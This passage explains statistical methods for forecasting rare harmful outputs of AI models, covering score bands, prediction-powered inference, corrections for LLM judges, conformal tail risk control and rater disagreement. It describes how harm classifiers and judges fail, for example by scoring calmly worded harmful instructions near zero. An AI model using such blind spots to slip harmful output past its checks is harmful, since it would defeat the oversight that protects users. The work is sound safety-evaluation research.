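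A misleading score can make selective labelling worse than random labelling. In one test on breast cancer data, choosing items by score without bands was slightly less efficient than choosing at random. A harm classifier would cause the same problem if it assigned a score near zero to calmly worded instructions for making a poison. The forecaster can reduce this risk by also grouping outputs by another feature, such as the topic of the request. Suppose 10,000 of the low-scoring outputs answer questions about weapons or drugs. If the forecaster labelled 1,000 of these and found them all harmless, they could set an upper limit of about 30 harmful outputs in that group, but they would learn nothing about the other 980,000 low-scoring outputs.

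### Prediction-powered inference

Score bands use the scores only to decide what people read. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, also uses them in the estimate. For a rate of harm, it works as follows:

1. Average the scores of all N unlabelled outputs.
2. Have people label n randomly chosen outputs, with Y = 1 for harmful and Y = 0 for harmless, and average the difference s − Y between score and label.
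3. Subtract the second average from the first.

If the classifier's scores are too high by 0.016 on average, step 2 measures that excess and step 3 removes it. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 · √(σ²_(s−Y)/n + σ²_s/N),

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in the subscript. As both samples grow, the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, however bad the classifier is. The guarantee requires that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same distribution and that the classifier did not learn from the labelled ones.

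The interval remains valid with a bad classifier, but it can be wide. Suppose the outputs in the three bands above score 0.95, 0.7 and 0.01 respectively, and the table's estimates are exactly right. The million outputs then include 9,150 harmless ones with high scores and only 850 harmful ones. These false alarms make s − Y vary more than Y does, so the prediction-powered interval would be 2.3 times as wide as one from the same random labels without the scores.

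*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by multiplying the scores by a weight λ in both averages. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with a suitable λ its variance is no higher than that of an estimate from the labels alone. In this example the best λ is about 0.13, which makes the interval only 5% to 6% narrower than the one from the labels alone. Choosing which outputs to label helps far more here than correcting the estimate afterwards.

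Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found something similar when they tested the two uses of a score separately on human preference data. After they divided the items into ten score bands, the best fixed correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. They recommend starting with score bands and allocating labels in proportion to band size. That allocation suits preference data, where both outcomes are common, but in this example it would give the top band only two of the 2,000 labels.

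The intervals are also least reliable when harm is rare. With 2,000 random labels and a true rate of 850 in a million, there is an 18% chance that the sample contains no harmful outputs. The estimated best λ is then zero, and the interval contains only zero.

More recent methods use earlier labels to choose which item to label next. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, update a predictor after every label and use it to pick the next unlabelled item. They divide each measured error by the chance of picking that item, which keeps the estimate unbiased as long as every remaining item has some chance of being picked. The interval is again only approximate for a limited number of labels, and they added a correction because their original formula sometimes made it too narrow. In their experiments, they favour items with predictions near 0.5. With a harm classifier, this approach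 would rarely select a harmful output that scores near zero, and when it did, that one output would dominate the estimate.

### Correcting a judge's verdicts

When a judge returns verdicts instead of scores, the forecaster can use human labels to estimate its error rates and then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares the assumptions behind this correction and prediction-powered inference. Rogan–Gladen requires only that the judge's detection rate t and false-positive rate f be the same on the labelled outputs as on the rest, while prediction-powered inference requires the whole distribution of errors to be the same. That stronger assumption generally fails when the base rate changes, as it does if the labelled set deliberately contains a higher proportion of harmful outputs than deployment.

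The correction doesn't always justify the effort. The same paper asks when it gives a lower variance than using the human labels directly. With many labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the condition is

π(1 − π)(t − f)² ≥ (1 − π)f(1 − f) + πt(1 − t),

where π is the base rate. None of seven judges met it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark. For rare harm and a detection rate of 90%, the condition reduces to f < 0.72π. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the judge could wrongly flag at most about 7 harmless outputs in a million.

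A developer may want to show only that the rate of harm is below some limit α. *Noisy but Valid* gives a test that limits the chance of passing an unsafe model to, say, 5%. People label a small set to estimate the judge's true and false positive rates, t and f, and the judge labels a large set. The model passes if the share the judge flags is below f + (t − f)α by a margin that covers the uncertainty in all three measurements. The paper illustrates the test with α = 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels.

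Far more human labels are needed when harm is rare. For example, the limit might be 1 harmful output in 10,000, with a judge that detects 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The margin would then be so large that even a harmless model would usually fail unless people had labelled about 330,000 harmless outputs. Without the judge, about 30,000 human labels with no harm found would be enough.

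A single pair of error rates may also be misleading if the judge is accurate on threats but poor on technical instructions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* extends its method to allow different rates in different regions of the output space, which requires separate labels for each region.

### Controlling the tail average

Labels can also be used to limit harm instead of estimating it. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use them to set a cutoff on the classifier's score so that the worst human ratings stay below a target on average. Their measure is a tail average, such as the mean over the worst 10% of prompts. The method has five steps:

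1. Sample several replies to each of n prompts, score them with the classifier, and have people rate every reply for harm.
2. For a given cutoff, discard the replies that score at or above it, and record the worst human rating among the rest. If none remain, the model declines to answer and the rating is zero.
3. Calculate the tail average of these worst ratings over the n prompts, and add a margin for sampling error (1.645 standard errors for 95% confidence).
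4. Raise the cutoff from the bottom of the scale for as long as the result stays at or below the target.
5. In deployment, sample replies until one scores below the chosen cutoff.

In the limit of large n, the tail average of human ratings meets the target with at least 95% probability. This holds even if the classifier ranks replies badly, but the method then sets a lower cutoff, and the model has to sample more replies before one passes.

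The researchers tested this on 10,000 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, with 40 replies to each from Llama 2 7B. They removed poor and repetitive replies and kept at most 32 per prompt. Detoxify scores stood in for human ratings. The classifier was another version of Detoxify, retrained on a biased sample so that the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78. They set the cutoff on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, with targets from 0.15 to 0.35 for the mean over the worst 50%, 25% or 10%.

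The realized tail averages stayed within the targets at all three correlations, and a higher correlation reduced the number of replies the model had to sample. These results support the statistics but don't show how well the method works with human raters, who may differ from Detoxify in ways that a retrained Detoxify does not reproduce. They would also have had to read up to 192,000 replies to set the cutoff.

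A deployment forecast also concerns a much thinner tail than the worst 10% of prompts. A sample of 6,000 prompts probably contains none of a kind that occurs once in 100,000. Chen and colleagues describe more cautious versions of the method whose guarantees hold for any sample size. Under the formula for the simplest version, 6,000 prompts give no information about the worst 1.75%, so the method has to assume the maximum rating for that portion. No cutoff would then meet a target for the worst 1%, and the model would have to decline every prompt. All versions assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

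### Above the highest labelled score

The discussion so far covers only outputs that people could label. A tail fit estimates how often outputs will score higher than any in the test, and the test contains no such outputs for people to label. A forecast of harm therefore extends two curves beyond the data, one for how often each score occurs and one for how often outputs with that score are harmful.

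In the worked example, the highest logit in the test was −1.0, and the line predicted that 32 of 100,000 outputs would have logits above 0 and one would have a logit above 3.0. Suppose labelling has established the exact harmful share at every logit z up to −1.0, and that this share is 1/(1 + e^(1−z)). One forecaster assumes that the curve keeps rising beyond −1.0, while another assumes that it levels off there, perhaps because higher scores reflect more swearing rather than more harm.

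| | Curve keeps rising | Curve levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share at a logit of −3.0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Harmful share at a logit of −1.0 | 12% | 12% |
| Harmful share at a logit of 3.0 | 88% | 12% |
| Harmful outputs among the 32 above 0 | 14 | 4 |

The two curves agree on every label and every output in the test, so more labels from this test would not help to choose between them. Both curves also use the same tail fit, so the difference between 14 and 4 is in addition to that fit's own uncertainty.

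Labelling higher-scoring texts from elsewhere, such as online comments, would fill in the missing range. But the forecaster would have to assume that a comment with a logit of 3.0 is as likely to be harmful as a model's output with the same logit, and the classifier's errors may well differ between the two. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which recalibrates judges separately for different groups of texts, warns that the method may not protect groups absent from the calibration data.

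A less safe version of the model, like those in the previous section, can provide texts closer to the right population. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, 2026) measure how safety training changed the model's word probabilities and use that change to make failures more common. They then label outputs from the amplified model and extrapolate back to the original. With up to about 1,000 labels, plus a scan that needs none, they estimated failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 for versions of Qwen3-8B. This uses labels efficiently because people read outputs that are often harmful. Like Pernice and Aranguri's method, it extrapolates from one model to another instead of from lower scores to higher ones, and it depends on the trend holding.

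### When raters disagree

These corrections treat the human label as the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* explicitly assumes that either people don't disagree or some rule settles their disagreements. For toxicity, the choice of rule can matter more than the sampling error. Vidgen and colleagues' five annotators each marked between 12 and 103 tweets as toxic. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.37, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

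Some disagreement comes from carelessness, which matters most in the low band. If a rater mistakenly marks one harmless text in 1,000 as harmful, this falsely adds 990 harmful outputs on average to the low band in the example, more than the whole estimate of 850. Rereading the few texts marked harmful would remove most of these mistakes with little extra work, but it wouldn't recover harmful texts that the rater had missed.

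Other disagreements are about what counts as harm, and more readings don't resolve them. In the low band, it matters a great deal whether harm is defined by one reader's opinion or a panel's verdict. If each of the band's 990,000 outputs would offend one reader in 1,000, the band holds the equivalent of 990 harmful outputs by share of readers, but almost none by a majority vote of five readers. Both totals are correct for their definitions, so a forecaster has to choose a definition before there is a true rate to estimate. Welbl and colleagues say that experts may disagree even with improved definitions, and they describe what to measure as an open challenge.

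A forecaster can at least show how much the result depends on whose labels are used by making a separate forecast from each annotator's labels. Vidgen and colleagues fitted a separate calibration curve for each annotator, which is the main step in making such forecasts. Their combined curve was least certain for scores of roughly 0.5 to 0.8, where the annotators disagreed most, and they suggested focusing further labeling there. A tail fit may need labels at higher scores instead.

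### Harms that ordinary raters can't judge

Ordinary readers are the right judges of whether a comment is insulting, because the definition of toxicity refers to their reactions, but they are poor judges of whether instructions for a poison would work. A reader without training in chemistry may mark a confident but useless recipe as harmful and pass a correct one that uses unfamiliar names. Five such readers could all agree and still be wrong, so high agreement doesn't show that the labels are accurate.

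Experts can judge these texts better, but their time is scarce. A budget that pays for 1,000 ordinary labels in the low band might pay for only 100 expert ones. If no harm is found in either case, the 95% upper bound is about 3,000 harmful outputs with the ordinary labels and about 29,000 with the expert ones. Even experts usually have to judge by reading, since testing the instructions could be dangerous or illegal.

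To save expert time, ordinary readers could pick out every text that gives technical help on a listed subject, and experts could read only those. The ordinary readers would then need to recognize the subject but not judge the quality of the advice. They could still miss a synthesis described without naming its product, or a harmful function in a long piece of code. To measure how often that happens, experts would have to read a sample of the texts that the ordinary readers did not pick out, and those texts are another large group with very little harm in it.
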